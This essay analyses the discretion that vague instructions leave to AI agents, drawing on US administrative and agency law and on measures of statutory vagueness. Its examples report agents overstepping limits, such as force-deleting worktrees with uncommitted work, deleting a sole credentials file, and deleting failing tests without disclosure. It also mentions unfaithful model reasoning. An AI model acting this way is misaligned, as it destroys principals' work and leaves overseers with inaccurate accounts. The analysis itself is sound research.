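# Measuring the discretion that vague instructions leave to AI agents

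## What does a natural-language instruction leave for an AI agent to decide?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over several steps towards a goal. Its principal is the person or body that instructs it and on whose behalf it acts. Principals give instructions in ordinary language, which rarely settles every choice a piece of work involves, so the agent decides the rest. The agent therefore has discretion that nobody expressly granted, much as a government agency does when a statute tells it to act in the "public interest". Researchers have started to measure this discretion, and a single instruction about computer housekeeping illustrates most of what they measure.

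### Why an instruction ends in action

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns this text into action. It gives the model context, runs its tool calls and determines when to consult a person. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the cycle for a coding agent. The harness calls the model, handles the tool request in the model's output and returns the result, repeating this loop until the harness stops it. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, separates the harness from the environment, the files, browsers and databases where the agent's actions take effect.

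When an AI system only produces text, a person can catch a misreading before it has consequences. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, contrast a coding assistant that suggests code with GPT-Engineer, a program from 2023 that writes code and then runs it. Someone who receives a suggestion can read it and change whatever isn't quite what they meant, and so decide what the request left open. The agent's user may see only the result. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives a more harmful example, in which a chatbot can explain how to run a phishing campaign and an agent can run one.

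An agent may also have more than one principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, applies the word both to businesses that build products on the model and to the people who use those products. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests the model should weigh even though it does not act for them. A colleague whose work an agent deletes is usually a third party in this sense.

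### One instruction and the gaps in it

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up the old branches in our code repository". A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. A branch, as the software developer Simon Willison explains, lets people build and try out changes separately, then merge them into the main version once they are ready. A repository can be kept on one machine, or its owners can publish it to a "remote", a copy elsewhere that a whole team may use. Old branches accumulate, and many are safe to delete because their work is already in the main version, but some hold the only copy of something.

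To carry out the instruction the agent has to make at least these choices:

| Choice | Kind of choice | Why the words leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the branches, or archive them under a label | Means | Ambiguity: "clean up" covers both |
| Work on the programmer's own copy or on the team's remote | Means | Ambiguity: "our code repository" fits either |
| Whether saving unmerged work comes before a short list | Priority | Missing information |
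| Whether a colleague's wish to keep a branch counts | Priority | Missing information |
| How long a branch must lie untouched to be "old" | Trade-off | Vagueness |
| Whether to show the list and ask first | Trade-off | Missing information |

Means are ways of carrying out the task. A priority determines which aim comes first when two conflict, and a trade-off determines how much of one to give up for another. A short cut-off for "old" makes the repository tidier but includes more work that is still in use, and asking the programmer a question lowers the risk of a mistake but takes a minute of their attention. These categories can overlap. An agent that deletes instead of archiving has chosen a means and has also put tidiness ahead of being able to undo the change.

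The three kinds of gap in the right-hand column behave differently. An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), a thesis on questions that people ask language models, gives the example "Nora told Sarah that she won the prize", in which "she" may be either woman. For agents, the troublesome cases are often verbs, such as "clean up". *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes instructions with the word "finalize", which can mean saving a document or sending it. The models tested acted on such verbs without mentioning the second reading.

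A vague word has one meaning but no sharp limit. Huang borrows an example from the linguist Kennedy, in which coffee beans at $1.50 a pound are not expensive by most standards, beans at $20 are, and people find it hard to say whether beans at $9.25 are. "Old" is vague in the same way. A branch that nobody has touched for three years is old and one created yesterday is not, but no further fact about English will settle whether a branch left idle for ten weeks is old.

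Missing information means that a needed detail is absent. "Paracetamol is better" is a complete sentence, but a listener still has to know what it is better than. The branch instruction contains nothing about asking first, so interpreting its words can't settle whether the agent should ask.

Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information call for different repairs. Someone can resolve an ambiguity by choosing from a short list of readings (own copy or remote?), while vagueness needs a threshold chosen from a continuum. Missing information is arguably the hardest to catch, because the sentence may contain nothing odd. Even an obvious gap may not stop an agent. One *AgentAbstain* task used the instruction "Find the email from about Noah Patel's birth details". The sender was missing and several emails in the mailbox could have fitted, but the model went ahead.

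Not all researchers classify these gaps the same way. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents, classifies each gap by the part of the task it affects (the goal, the context or the constraints on how to do it) and by whether that part is ambiguous or missing. Its "ambiguous" category includes vagueness. In one task, for example, a request for a precise line count becomes a request for a suitable summary. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) instead distinguishes three things an instruction can separately leave open, which are the action, the object and the environment. In the branch example, these are what "clean up" means, which branches count, and whether the work is done on a private copy or a shared one. *LHAW* (2026) covers only missing information, not competing interpretations. Two experiments on "underspecified" tasks may therefore have removed different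 things from the instructions, so comparing their results can be misleading.

An instruction is underspecified here if, read in context, it does not settle a choice the agent must make to carry it out. Missing constraints are especially common. Anwar and colleagues point out that users tend not to mention what should stay unchanged. Someone who asks an agent to clean up branches doesn't add that it must keep the current release, leave the build settings alone and not email the whole team about it. No principal could state every such constraint, because the list is endless.

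### Explicit and implicit discretion

Discretion is explicit when the principal expressly gives the agent a choice, as in "pick whichever supplier you like", and implicit when the choice falls to the agent because the instruction does not settle it. Most instructions leave some of both. If the programmer had written "delete whichever branches you think are dead", the agent would have explicit discretion over which branches to delete. It would still have implicit discretion over whether to delete them from the team's remote too and whether to warn anyone.

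Kolt uses an example in which the instruction leaves more open than it specifies. A user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to turn the money into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction specifies the sum, the deadline and, loosely, the venue. Before it can earn anything, the agent must decide which platform to use, what kinds of transaction to make, which customers to target and how to market to them.

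*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for designing agents, gives three reasons why users leave so much unsaid: they may not realise that they need to be specific, they may not know what the agent can and cannot do, or their wording may be ambiguous. All three are unintentional. Kolt, drawing on the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's work on human agents, adds that a principal may also stay silent on purpose, because the agent has better training and will be better placed to decide when the time comes, or because nobody could list every contingency in advance.

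Deliberate silence still counts as implicit discretion here, since the principal expressed nothing. A programmer who trusts the agent to choose a sensible cut-off may type the same sentence as one who never thought about cut-offs. A reader who has only that sentence cannot tell the two programmers apart, even though they would react very differently to a bad choice.

### How context closes a gap, and sometimes fails to

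Almost any instruction seems to leave a great deal undecided when read word by word. People understand each other anyway because they share a background. Huang treats leaving things out as efficient communication, because it saves the speaker effort and the listener can usually fill in what is missing. This fails when the listener lacks that background. For example, when asked "When did we become a unified country?", the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct took "we" to mean the United States.

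For the branch instruction, the background might be an earlier message ("the ones left over from the spring migration"), the team's custom of always archiving branches instead of deleting them, or a standing instruction in a file that the agent reads at the start of every task. *LHAW* notes that agents may also infer a missing detail by exploring their environment, for instance by listing the contents of a folder. A coding agent can check in seconds which branches have already been merged into the main version. D'Oro and colleagues define personalisation as the ability to work out a user's intent without having to ask. Background and exploration can each settle a choice that the wording of the request leaves open.

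Other context consists of standards so ordinary that nobody states them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In their examples, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. A user who wants a bug fixed probably wants to hear about other bugs the model notices, though not necessarily to have them fixed, and does not want the program rewritten in another programming language.

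Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees* is a first-hand account of a request that relied on such a standard. The request was to "clean up" unused worktrees, which are extra working folders attached to one repository. Git, the software that manages the repository, refuses to delete a worktree containing changes that haven't been committed to the repository unless the user forces it to. The agent forced the deletion, and uncommitted work was lost. The author remarks that a human developer would have shown the list first, a step too obvious for anyone to think of requesting. This is one anecdote from a company blog, but the request is nearly the same as the one in the branch example, and the damage came from the gap listed in the last row of the table.

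When standing instructions conflict with existing code, a task may leave the agent to decide which to follow. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) studied projects in which the code conflicted with AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. Without further guidance, Claude Code followed the existing code in 7.5% of its choices and Codex CLI in 0.8%. After the researchers added one sentence of guidance, those shares rose to 94.4% and 88.3%. In 20 of its 80 runs without the sentence, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those 20 runs the project's original tests then failed.

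The phrase "read with its context" raises a harder difficulty, which is whose context counts. The team's custom of archiving may be known only to its members. The branch instruction then leaves little open to a colleague of five years, but a great deal to an agent whose harness has loaded nothing about the custom. An agent that deletes has broken its instruction if the principal's context counts, but has made a bad choice within its discretion if only the agent's context counts. Either view is defensible, but a measure of discretion has to adopt one, because the same run scores differently under each.

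### What the instruction permits, what the agent does, and what it costs

The permitted set is the collection of materially different courses of action that an instruction, read in context, does not rule out. An agent making four of the choices in the branch example might consider four cut-offs for "old" (30, 60, 90 or 180 days), two treatments (archive or delete), two places (own copy or remote) and two procedures (ask first or go ahead), which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. If every branch has either changed this month or been untouched for over a year, all four cut-offs select the same branches, so only 8 courses differ materially. A standing instruction to archive and never delete reduces the number to 4.

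The instruction allows four courses of action, but the agent might take the same one on every run because that is its default, the thing it usually does when an instruction leaves the choice open. An observer would see no variation and might conclude that the instruction was precise, even though it allowed three other courses. An observer could also overestimate how much the instruction left open, because varied behaviour may include actions that the instruction never allowed.

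It can be hard to tell whether an agent has chosen among the actions an instruction permits or gone beyond them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which four coding agents received the same colloquial request to clean up a directory of five files: two project files, two pieces of trash, and .env.old, which held the only copy of a set of credentials for a live system. Each agent kept a different subset of the files, and three of the four deleted the credentials. The paper counts only the removal of the two trash files as authorised and classes all four outcomes as overeager, so on its reading every agent went beyond what was permitted. A more lenient reader might argue that "clean up" plausibly covers a backup with "old" in its name, and that the three agents that deleted it made a permitted but disastrous choice. Both readings fit the same deletions, so behaviour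 alone cannot show where the permitted set ends, and somebody has to decide that on other grounds. Writing the boundary into the request does not help, because, as the paper observes, the agent can then match the text instead of inferring the boundary.

How much a choice matters to the principal is a third quantity, and it need not follow the other two. An instruction may leave the agent free to label an archived branch "old" or "archive", but that choice is trivial. Deleting unmerged work from the shared remote is a single yes-or-no choice that could set a colleague back a month. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) distinguishes such cases by labelling each of an agent's actions on several dimensions. In one audited session, the user wants a bug fixed in a single file that parses dates. The agent fixes it, then reformats the file, deletes two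 failing tests elsewhere, and changes a setting in the project's automatic checks. None of the three extras was necessary for the fix. The reformatting is easy to undo, and the agent mentioned it. Deleting the tests broke an explicit limit and the agent didn't mention it, though the tests are still in the project's history. The agent disclosed the changed setting, but the whole team relies on those checks. A bare count of out-of-scope actions would be three, and it would not show which actions broke a limit, were disclosed, could be easily undone, or affected other people.

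### Why a more capable agent has more latitude

An agent's latitude can grow while the wording of its instruction stays the same. If P is the permitted set and F is the set of courses of action that a particular agent can carry out, the agent's practical latitude is their overlap, P ∩ F. A chatbot told to clean up old branches can only print a list of suggested deletions. An agent that can run commands on the programmer's machine can delete local branches and, with the right credentials, the team's as well. With messaging and scheduling tools, it can also write to each branch's author or set up a job that repeats the clean-up every Friday. The instruction neither mentions nor rules out any of these actions. When F grows and P stays fixed, the overlap grows or stays the same.

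Human agents raise the same issue. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that a fiduciary (someone entrusted with power on another's behalf) may use that power for fewer purposes than they could. The gap between permitted and possible uses widens as the agent becomes more capable. A principal also tends to write instructions with familiar methods in mind, and has no reason to forbid one that did not exist the last time the job came up. Anwar and colleagues note that extra abilities also often widen the area an agent can affect and amplify the consequences of its failures.

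"Capable" here describes the model and the harness together. Liu argues for judging agentic capability by that pair. Latitude should be judged the same way, because an operator who withdraws the credentials for the remote, or requires approval for every deletion, shrinks F without changing the model or the instruction.

The argument assumes that P stays fixed, but the permitted set as the agent understands it may shrink when a better agent finds more context. Such an agent might read the contributor guide, see that the team archives branches, and notice that a colleague committed to one of the "old" branches on Tuesday. It would then find fewer choices open than a less skilled agent would. Greater reach still enlarges what the agent can do, so the net effect probably depends on what kind of gap the request leaves. Careful reading can uncover a custom that the request left out, but it cannot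 find a sharp limit for "old" if the team has never had one.

Principals can reduce an agent's latitude by specifying how to do a task as well as what to achieve. Anwar and colleagues suggest that this might rule out inventive solutions along with unpleasant surprises. "On my machine only, delete the branches already merged into main, and list the rest for me" is a much safer instruction than the original, but the programmer then has to go through the remaining branches by hand, which was presumably the part worth delegating.

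## Is a vague mandate a grant of power?

American courts have spent about a century deciding how much power a vague statute gives the government agency that carries it out. Common-law courts have dealt with a similar problem for longer, because employers and clients also give unclear instructions to the people who act for them. Since 2024, US courts have not accepted that a statute gives an agency power merely because it is unclear, but a human agent with an unclear instruction can still generally act on a reasonable reading of it.

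Under US law, an agency's discretion depends on whether the Constitution lets Congress delegate that much power and whether Congress did so in the statute at issue. "Public interest" mandates have mostly raised the constitutional question. The *Chevron* rule and the case that ended it were about how to read the statute.

### The "public interest" and the intelligible principle

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and let it license broadcasters when this would serve the public interest, convenience or necessity. Read alone, those words exclude almost nothing. The National Broadcasting Company challenged FCC rules restricting the contracts that radio networks could make with stations, but the Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943. The Court called it "a mistaken assumption" that "public interest" meant public welfare in general, and found the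 phrase's limits in the Act's purpose, its other requirements and the surrounding text. The Court quoted the "mistaken assumption" passage again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

These limits can exclude good causes too. In 1976 civil rights groups wanted the Federal Power Commission, which regulated gas and electricity, to bar employment discrimination at the companies it supervised. The Court held that the phrase "public interest" in the Commission's statutes did not give it that power, because the phrase took its meaning from the statutes' purposes.

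Under the Constitution, Congress can delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle", a a phrase from a 1928 case about customs duties. Congress must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The more power the agency has, the more guidance Congress must give. An agency whose rules affect the whole national economy needs a good deal of guidance, while one deciding which grain stores count as "country elevators" needs very little.

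The test is lenient, and only two statutes have ever failed it, both in 1935. One let the President ban the transport of certain petroleum products but gave no criterion for when to do so. The other let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for trades across the country and offered little guidance beyond general aims such as rehabilitating the economy. The Court has upheld mandates to set "just and reasonable" rates, to prevent companies from distributing voting power "unfairly or inequitably", and to choose air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

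*Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidises communications services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers pay for it. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected costs by the carriers' projected revenue, and each carrier pays that fraction of its own revenue. In the first quarter of 2022 the fraction was 25.2%. Congress had set no rate or cap, and required only that the contributions be "sufficient" for the programme. Consumers' Research, the group challenging the fund, argued that the payments were taxes and that Congress could not delegate a power to tax without setting a numerical limit.

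The US Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. Justice Kagan's majority opinion treats "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrive, the friend has not followed instructions. The majority relied on the rest of the statute to determine what the money must be sufficient for. Under the statute, a subsidised service must be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already in use by a substantial majority of residential customers.

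Kagan also pointed out that the challengers' rule would have approved a law letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, because that law contains a number. This matters for measuring discretion because an instruction can set a precise limit and still leave enormous latitude, or contain no number and leave very little.

The majority and the three dissenters disagreed mainly about how the statute's parts fit together. The dissenters thought the FCC only had to consider the listed criteria and could trade one off against another, which would make the mandate far wider. The majority read every criterion as mandatory, but accepted that the FCC still had real choices, such as whether to give larger subsidies or spread them over more people. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that all three main opinions emphasise context and the link between how large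 a power is and how much guidance it needs.

### Chevron and the end of implied delegation

A statute can satisfy the intelligible-principle test and still leave a particular point unclear. From 1984 to 2024, courts resolved such points under the rule from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The case concerned the Clean Air Act, which regulated any "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states count a whole plant as one source, as if all its polluting equipment sat under a single bubble, rather than count each piece of equipment separately.

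Under *Chevron*'s two-step test, a court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, Congress's answer settled the matter. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even when the judges would have chosen another. The Court later justified this by presuming that when Congress left an ambiguity in a statute that an agency would carry out, it wanted the agency to have "whatever degree of discretion the ambiguity allows".

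This turns implicit discretion into a legal rule, under which greater ambiguity gives an agency more power. The rule seems to have mattered in practice. *Chevron's Pure Questions* (Hoopes, 2018) cites a study of the federal appeals courts by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, in which agencies won 77.4% of cases where the judges applied *Chevron* and 38.5% where they decided the question afresh. Part of that gap may come from differences between the cases, since judges did not choose at random when to apply *Chevron*.

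The US Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, partly because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". More broadly, the Court rejected the presumption that Congress leaves a statute ambiguous so that the agency can decide what it means. Legislators may leave a point unclear because they could not settle it or never thought about it, and Chief Justice Roberts suggested that perhaps most ambiguities are unintentional. Judges also routinely resolve ambiguities in cases that involve no agency, without supposing that the unclear words gave one party the right to decide. On this view, every statute has a best reading, and a reading is not permissible "if it is not the best".

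The government defended *Chevron* on the grounds that agencies know their subjects, that deference keeps federal law uniform, and that filling gaps is policy work for politically accountable officials. Roberts replied that courts can use an agency's expertise without being bound by its conclusion, that applying a wrong reading uniformly has little value, and that interpreting a statute is legal work even if the answer affects policy. Kagan, dissenting, thought that Congress's instructions sometimes don't settle the question. If she is right, a judge who announces the "best reading" in such a case is also choosing a policy.

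Roberts accepted that Congress can give agencies discretion and often has. Some statutes do so expressly, such as a labour law that exempts certain workers who provide companionship to people unable to care for themselves and leaves a cabinet secretary to define the terms. Others tell an agency to fill in the details of a scheme, or use a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that leaves it some flexibility. The court then decides where the delegated power ends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits.

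So *Loper Bright* leaves a good deal of discretion in place. Its examples roughly follow the difference between ambiguity and vagueness, although the opinion does not use the words in that way. "Stationary source" was ambiguous, while "reasonable" is vague. Hoopes had argued for almost this division before the ruling. If a provision is ambiguous, like the sentence "the boy saw the man with a telescope", Congress probably had one meaning in mind and a court should find it. A ban on vehicles in a park is vague when applied to a military truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. Deciding a case like that is closer to making policy, so the agency should do it.

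Under this division, "clean up" in the instruction to clean up old branches would have a best reading, either deleting or archiving, while "old" would let the agent choose from a range of acceptable cut-offs. The distinction is hard to apply consistently, though. Roberts criticised *Chevron* because judges could not agree on when a statute was ambiguous, and they may find it equally hard to agree on when a flexible word delegates a choice and when it just needs careful reading.

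Another part of the case law may transfer better. Even under *Chevron*, the justices refused to find grants of power of great economic and political importance in "modest words" or "vague terms", and expected Congress to make such grants expressly. Under a similar rule, an AI agent told to "clean up" could delete temporary files but not the only copy of a set of credentials. Anyone applying the rule would have to decide how serious the action is, but not what "clean up" means in general.

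### Human agents and the reasonable reading

The common law of agency governs relationships in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control, as a lawyer does for a client. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules, the agent must interpret the principal's words, conduct and situation and infer "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes actual authority, the power a principal has really given, in terms of the agent's reasonable understanding. An agent who reasonably misunderstands an instruction can therefore still have acted with authority.

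The three legal rules would treat the same deletion of branches differently:

| Rule | Whose reading counts | When "clean up" authorises deletion |
|---|---|---|
| *Chevron* (1984–2024) | The agency's, within limits | If deleting is one permissible reading |
| *Loper Bright* (2024) | An independent judge's | If deleting is the best reading |
| Common law of agency | The agent's, if reasonable | If the agent reasonably believed that the programmer wanted deletion |

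The difference probably reflects who bears the consequences. An agency's reading of a statute binds members of the public who chose neither the agency nor the words, whereas a principal chose both and could have been clearer. The common-law rule also offers an answer to whose context counts. The agent must use what the principal has communicated and what a reasonable agent would gather from the situation, but need not know a custom that nobody mentioned and the repository doesn't show.

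A vague instruction lets a human agent choose how to serve the principal, but the agent must still be loyal to the principal. DeMott's *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014) uses this duty of loyalty as the benchmark for interpreting instructions. Without the principal's consent, an agent may not exploit a gap or an arguable ambiguity for their own benefit or a third party's. Serving the principal may sometimes even mean departing from an explicit instruction.

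This benchmark also saves principals work. The *Restatement* notes that without it, they would have to write longer and more specific instructions to close every loophole a self-interested agent might use.

Kolt argues that AI agents will need comparable rules, since their instructions will always be incomplete. A rule against illegal conduct is a useful start but settles few ordinary choices. Kolt therefore suggests a duty of loyalty to the user, perhaps with a presumption of disloyalty that the agent would have to rebut by explaining how its actions served the user. There is limited but growing evidence that current agents pursue interests of their own. A more immediate concern is that an agent might fill gaps in its instructions in favour of the commercial company that built it, for example by using a customer's confidential information to train new models.

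The legal standard is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a person. The *Restatement* requires agents to tell their principals important facts that they know or should know, but Kolt notes that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a language model "knows". Courts can also judge what a competent broker would have understood from brokers' training, customs and long record of disputes, but there is no settled idea of what a reasonable language model would have understood. Developers' written rules for their models supply part of such a standard, and people otherwise tend to fall back on what a human in the same job would have done.

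The common law can require a human agent to seek clarification, though each question reduces the benefit of delegating. Kolt mentions proposals to build "humble" AI agents, which remain uncertain about what their principals want and so ask more often. The FCC imposes a stricter rule on the private company that administers its subsidy fund. As the US Supreme Court noted in *Consumers' Research*, if the statute or the FCC's rules are unclear or don't cover a situation, the company must seek guidance from the FCC and may not resolve the point itself. This works for a company that prepares financial projections once a quarter, but a coding agent that makes dozens of small choices in an hour would stop constantly under the same rule.

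### Why principals are vague on purpose

Unclear wording is often a sensible choice rather than a defect, because being precise takes effort. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what the parties should do in every circumstance that could arise. Sitkoff (2013), writing about people who manage property or money for others, argues that a principal can almost never give instructions even for every contingency they anticipate.

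If an agent would handle a known contingency badly without an extra rule, the rule is worth writing when *n* × *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Here *n* is the number of times the principal will use the instruction, *p* is the chance that the contingency comes up in one use, *L* is the loss if the agent then chooses badly, and *c* is the effort of writing the rule. Suppose a rule takes ten minutes to write and covers a problem that occurs once in a hundred uses and wastes five hours. The expected loss is three minutes per use, so a programmer who will give the instruction once should leave the rule out, but a standing instruction for a whole team should include it, because the expected time saved exceeds ten minutes by the fourth use. The calculation can't be applied to contingencies that nobody has thought of, which may be the most dangerous ones.

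Incomplete-contract theory also covers terms that the parties could foresee but not enforce, because no court could verify compliance. It is much easier to verify that an agent made a profit than that it treated customers decently. An agent that responds strongly to whatever its principal can measure may therefore do well on the written goal at the expense of the unwritten one.

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), which Kolt counts among the most important work on the subject. They treat the reward that a designer gives an AI system as an incomplete contract. Human contracts also have gaps, but they usually work because law and culture supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can fill gaps in the same way. They wrote before today's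 AI agents existed. Language models have since been trained on an enormous amount of text about how people expect each other to behave, so an agent may now have more trouble applying an implied term at the right moment than knowing it.

Instructions may also be vague because their drafters disagreed. In *Chevron* the Court speculated that neither side in Congress had been able to build a majority for its preferred meaning, and that both had decided to take their chances with the agency. A software team could do the same in a shared instruction file. If one member wants old branches deleted and another wants them archived, they might settle on "keep the repository tidy" and leave the agent to choose. The team then has no single intention for the agent to discover, however well it reads the context.

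When a principal stays vague because the agent will be better informed, political scientists often describe the choice as a trade between information and bias. Suppose the right cut-off for an "old" branch varies between repositories with a standard deviation of σ days, and the principal's loss is the square of the error in days. If the principal fixes one number in advance, the best choice is the average, which gives an expected loss of σ². An agent that inspects the repository learns the right number but chooses one *b* days away from it, so a vague instruction gives a loss of *b*². The principal does better to leave the word vague when *b* is smaller than σ. If σ is 30 days and the agent's bias is 10 days, the expected loss is 100 with a vague instruction and 900 with a fixed number. If the bias is 40 days, the loss from a vague instruction rises to 1,600, and the fixed number is better.

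The model assumes that the agent learns the right answer. An AI agent can see when someone last changed a branch, but not that its author plans to return to it after a holiday. If the missing knowledge is in people's heads, a vague instruction benefits the principal much less.

Staton and Vanberg (2008), in *The Value of Vagueness*, argue that judges can have a motive for vagueness unrelated to saving effort, which is to conceal a government's defiance. They start from evidence that governments are less likely to implement vague judicial opinions than clear ones, and ask why judges would write vaguely at all. In their game-theoretic model, judges do so partly because they are unsure which policy will produce the outcome they want, which is also why legislatures delegate. But judges may also expect a government to ignore a clear order, which would expose the court's weakness, whereas nobody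 can easily show that the government has disobeyed a vague one. By writing vaguely, however, judges give up the pressure that visibly breaking a clear order would put on the government.

Vagueness makes disobedience harder to prove, and this drawback applies to AI agents too. A programmer who wrote "clean up" will find it harder to establish that the agent did something wrong than one who wrote "archive, never delete". So will a company trying to decide whether to blame its employee, its software supplier or its own instructions. The motive for being vague applies less well, because a programmer gains nothing by hiding an agent's disobedience.

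It is less clear whether drafters change how they write in response to how others read their work. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright's Penalty-Default Rule* (2026), a post from an advocacy group, discusses John Meisel's argument that the 2024 Loper Bright ruling will push Congress to write more precisely, since vague drafting may now leave decisions with judges. The post finds Meisel's predictions largely persuasive but adds that nobody yet knows whether they will come true. Evidence from a related doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of their own rules, gives some reason for doubt. Critics had argued that this deference would lead agencies to write vague rules on purpose. *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*, a study of federal rules from 1982 to 2016, found no measurable increase in vagueness in response to it.

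### Which safeguards an AI agent's principal has

The comparison between agencies and AI agents is weakest on supervision. Courts tolerate broad mandates partly because agencies work under supervision. A statute can give the FCC wide discretion over the "public interest" when the FCC has to explain its decisions, judges can overturn them, and Congress deals with the same agency year after year.

An AI agent's principal usually has no equivalent of a court, which is independent of both Congress and the agency and can set aside an unlawful rule. A programmer who objects to an agent's reading of an instruction is both the complainant and the judge, and often learns of that reading only when the work is finished. By then the agent may have done something irreversible, such as deleting a file that had no backup. A lawsuit might bring compensation, but it would not restore the file. The nearest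 substitute for a court is a harness that requires approval before certain actions. This can be stronger than a court because it prevents the harm, but it depends on somebody having predicted which actions would need approval. Kolt doubts more generally that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very quickly and at great scale.

The comparison between agencies and AI agents is mixed when it comes to giving reasons. For the carriers' contributions, the FCC's administrator must publish its cost estimates, with supporting documents, at least 60 days before the quarter begins, and the FCC can then revise them. An AI agent rarely gives such notice unless its harness makes it show a plan. A harness can, however, record every command the agent runs, which is a fuller record of conduct than most agencies leave. The agent's explanation of its conduct is less dependable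 than that record. Kolt cites research by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which the reasoning that language models wrote out did not always reflect what had determined their answers. Agencies give misleading reasons too, but a court can reject a decision if the evidence doesn't support the agency's reasons.

Repeated dealings discipline an agency because it remembers them and has something to lose. Congress can amend the statute or cut the budget, and courts have long given more weight to interpretations an agency has held consistently. An AI agent that someone uses every day may still lose a correction by the next day unless the harness has saved it. The agent also has no salary or career at stake, and a new version of the model may settle the same open choice differently. The company behind the agent has a reputation to protect, but it is unlikely to hear about one programmer's lost branches.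 The principal does have one advantage over Congress, which cannot test a statute on copies of an agency. A programmer can run the same instruction a hundred times on a disposable copy of the repository before letting the agent work on the real one.

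## How has vagueness been measured in statutes?

Political scientists wanted to measure discretion long before anyone gave instructions to an AI agent. They needed to test theories of delegation, which predict, for example, that Congress gives more power to a president who shares its aims. Testing that prediction requires a way to compare how much different laws leave open. Most measures count features that are easy to find in a text, such as delegating clauses or words like "reasonable". Other researchers have asked people, either the officials who hold the power or readers who judge what a text means.

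### Counting the clauses that delegate

The best-known measure comes from David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's book *Delegating Powers* (1999). As Bolton and Thrower (2015) explain in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, Epstein and O'Halloran took 257 significant federal laws and worked from summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress. For each law they calculated *D*, the share of its major provisions that delegate significant policy discretion to the executive branch. They then checked the law for 14 types of constraint, most of them procedural, such as time limits, reporting requirements and public hearings. Dividing the number of types present by 14 gives *C*. The law's discretion score is

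*D* − (*C* × *D*), which equals *D* × (1 − *C*).

The score runs from 0 to 1. Twenty-five of the laws scored 0 because no provision in the summary mentioned a delegation, and two scored 1.

The index counts delegating provisions but doesn't measure how broad they are. Suppose two laws have twenty provisions each. The first, a broadcasting law, has nineteen provisions on fines and paperwork and one that requires an agency to license stations in the "public interest". This law has no procedural constraints, so *D* is 1/20 and it scores 0.05. The second, a fishing law, has ten provisions that each delegate a minor decision, such as the colour of the permit or a fee between $10 and $12. It contains seven of the 14 types of constraint, so *D* and *C* are both 0.5 and it scores 0.25. The fishing law scores five times as high, even though it leaves its agency much less to decide.

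The score also depends on how the drafter numbers the clauses. O'Halloran, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Delegating Regulation*, used a similar method on 69 European Union financial laws. They counted each article as one provision, or each subsection if the article had any. If the broadcasting law's drafter split its broad clause into three subsections, for public interest, convenience and necessity, the law would have 3 delegating provisions out of 22. Its score would rise from 0.05 to 0.14, but the agency's power would stay the same. O'Halloran and colleagues recognise that delegations differ in breadth, and contrast a mandate to ensure the "safety and soundness" of the financial system with a cap on deposit interest rates. Their counts are better suited to showing who receives authority. They found that authority had shifted from member states towards EU agencies, while those agencies'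 discretion had barely changed.

Bolton and Thrower checked two of the extreme scores against the statutes and disagreed with both. A 1968 law with a score of 0 let the director of the Bureau of the Budget move unfilled jobs between agencies whenever the director thought it "necessary or appropriate". A 1961 law funding development in Latin America scored 1, the maximum, although it barred lending the money at excessive interest rates. The index missed that limit because the limit concerns policy, not procedure. The index also records only whether each type of constraint is present, so a law with a hundred time limits counts as less constrained than one with a single time limit and a single reporting requirement.

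Bolton and Thrower instead take the money that Congress gives an agency each year and weight it by the number of pages of instructions on how to spend it. This lets researchers follow one agency over time, which they can't do with an index built on one-off laws. However, the measure still treats a page of vague instructions the same as a page of precise ones.

### Reading grammar and vocabulary

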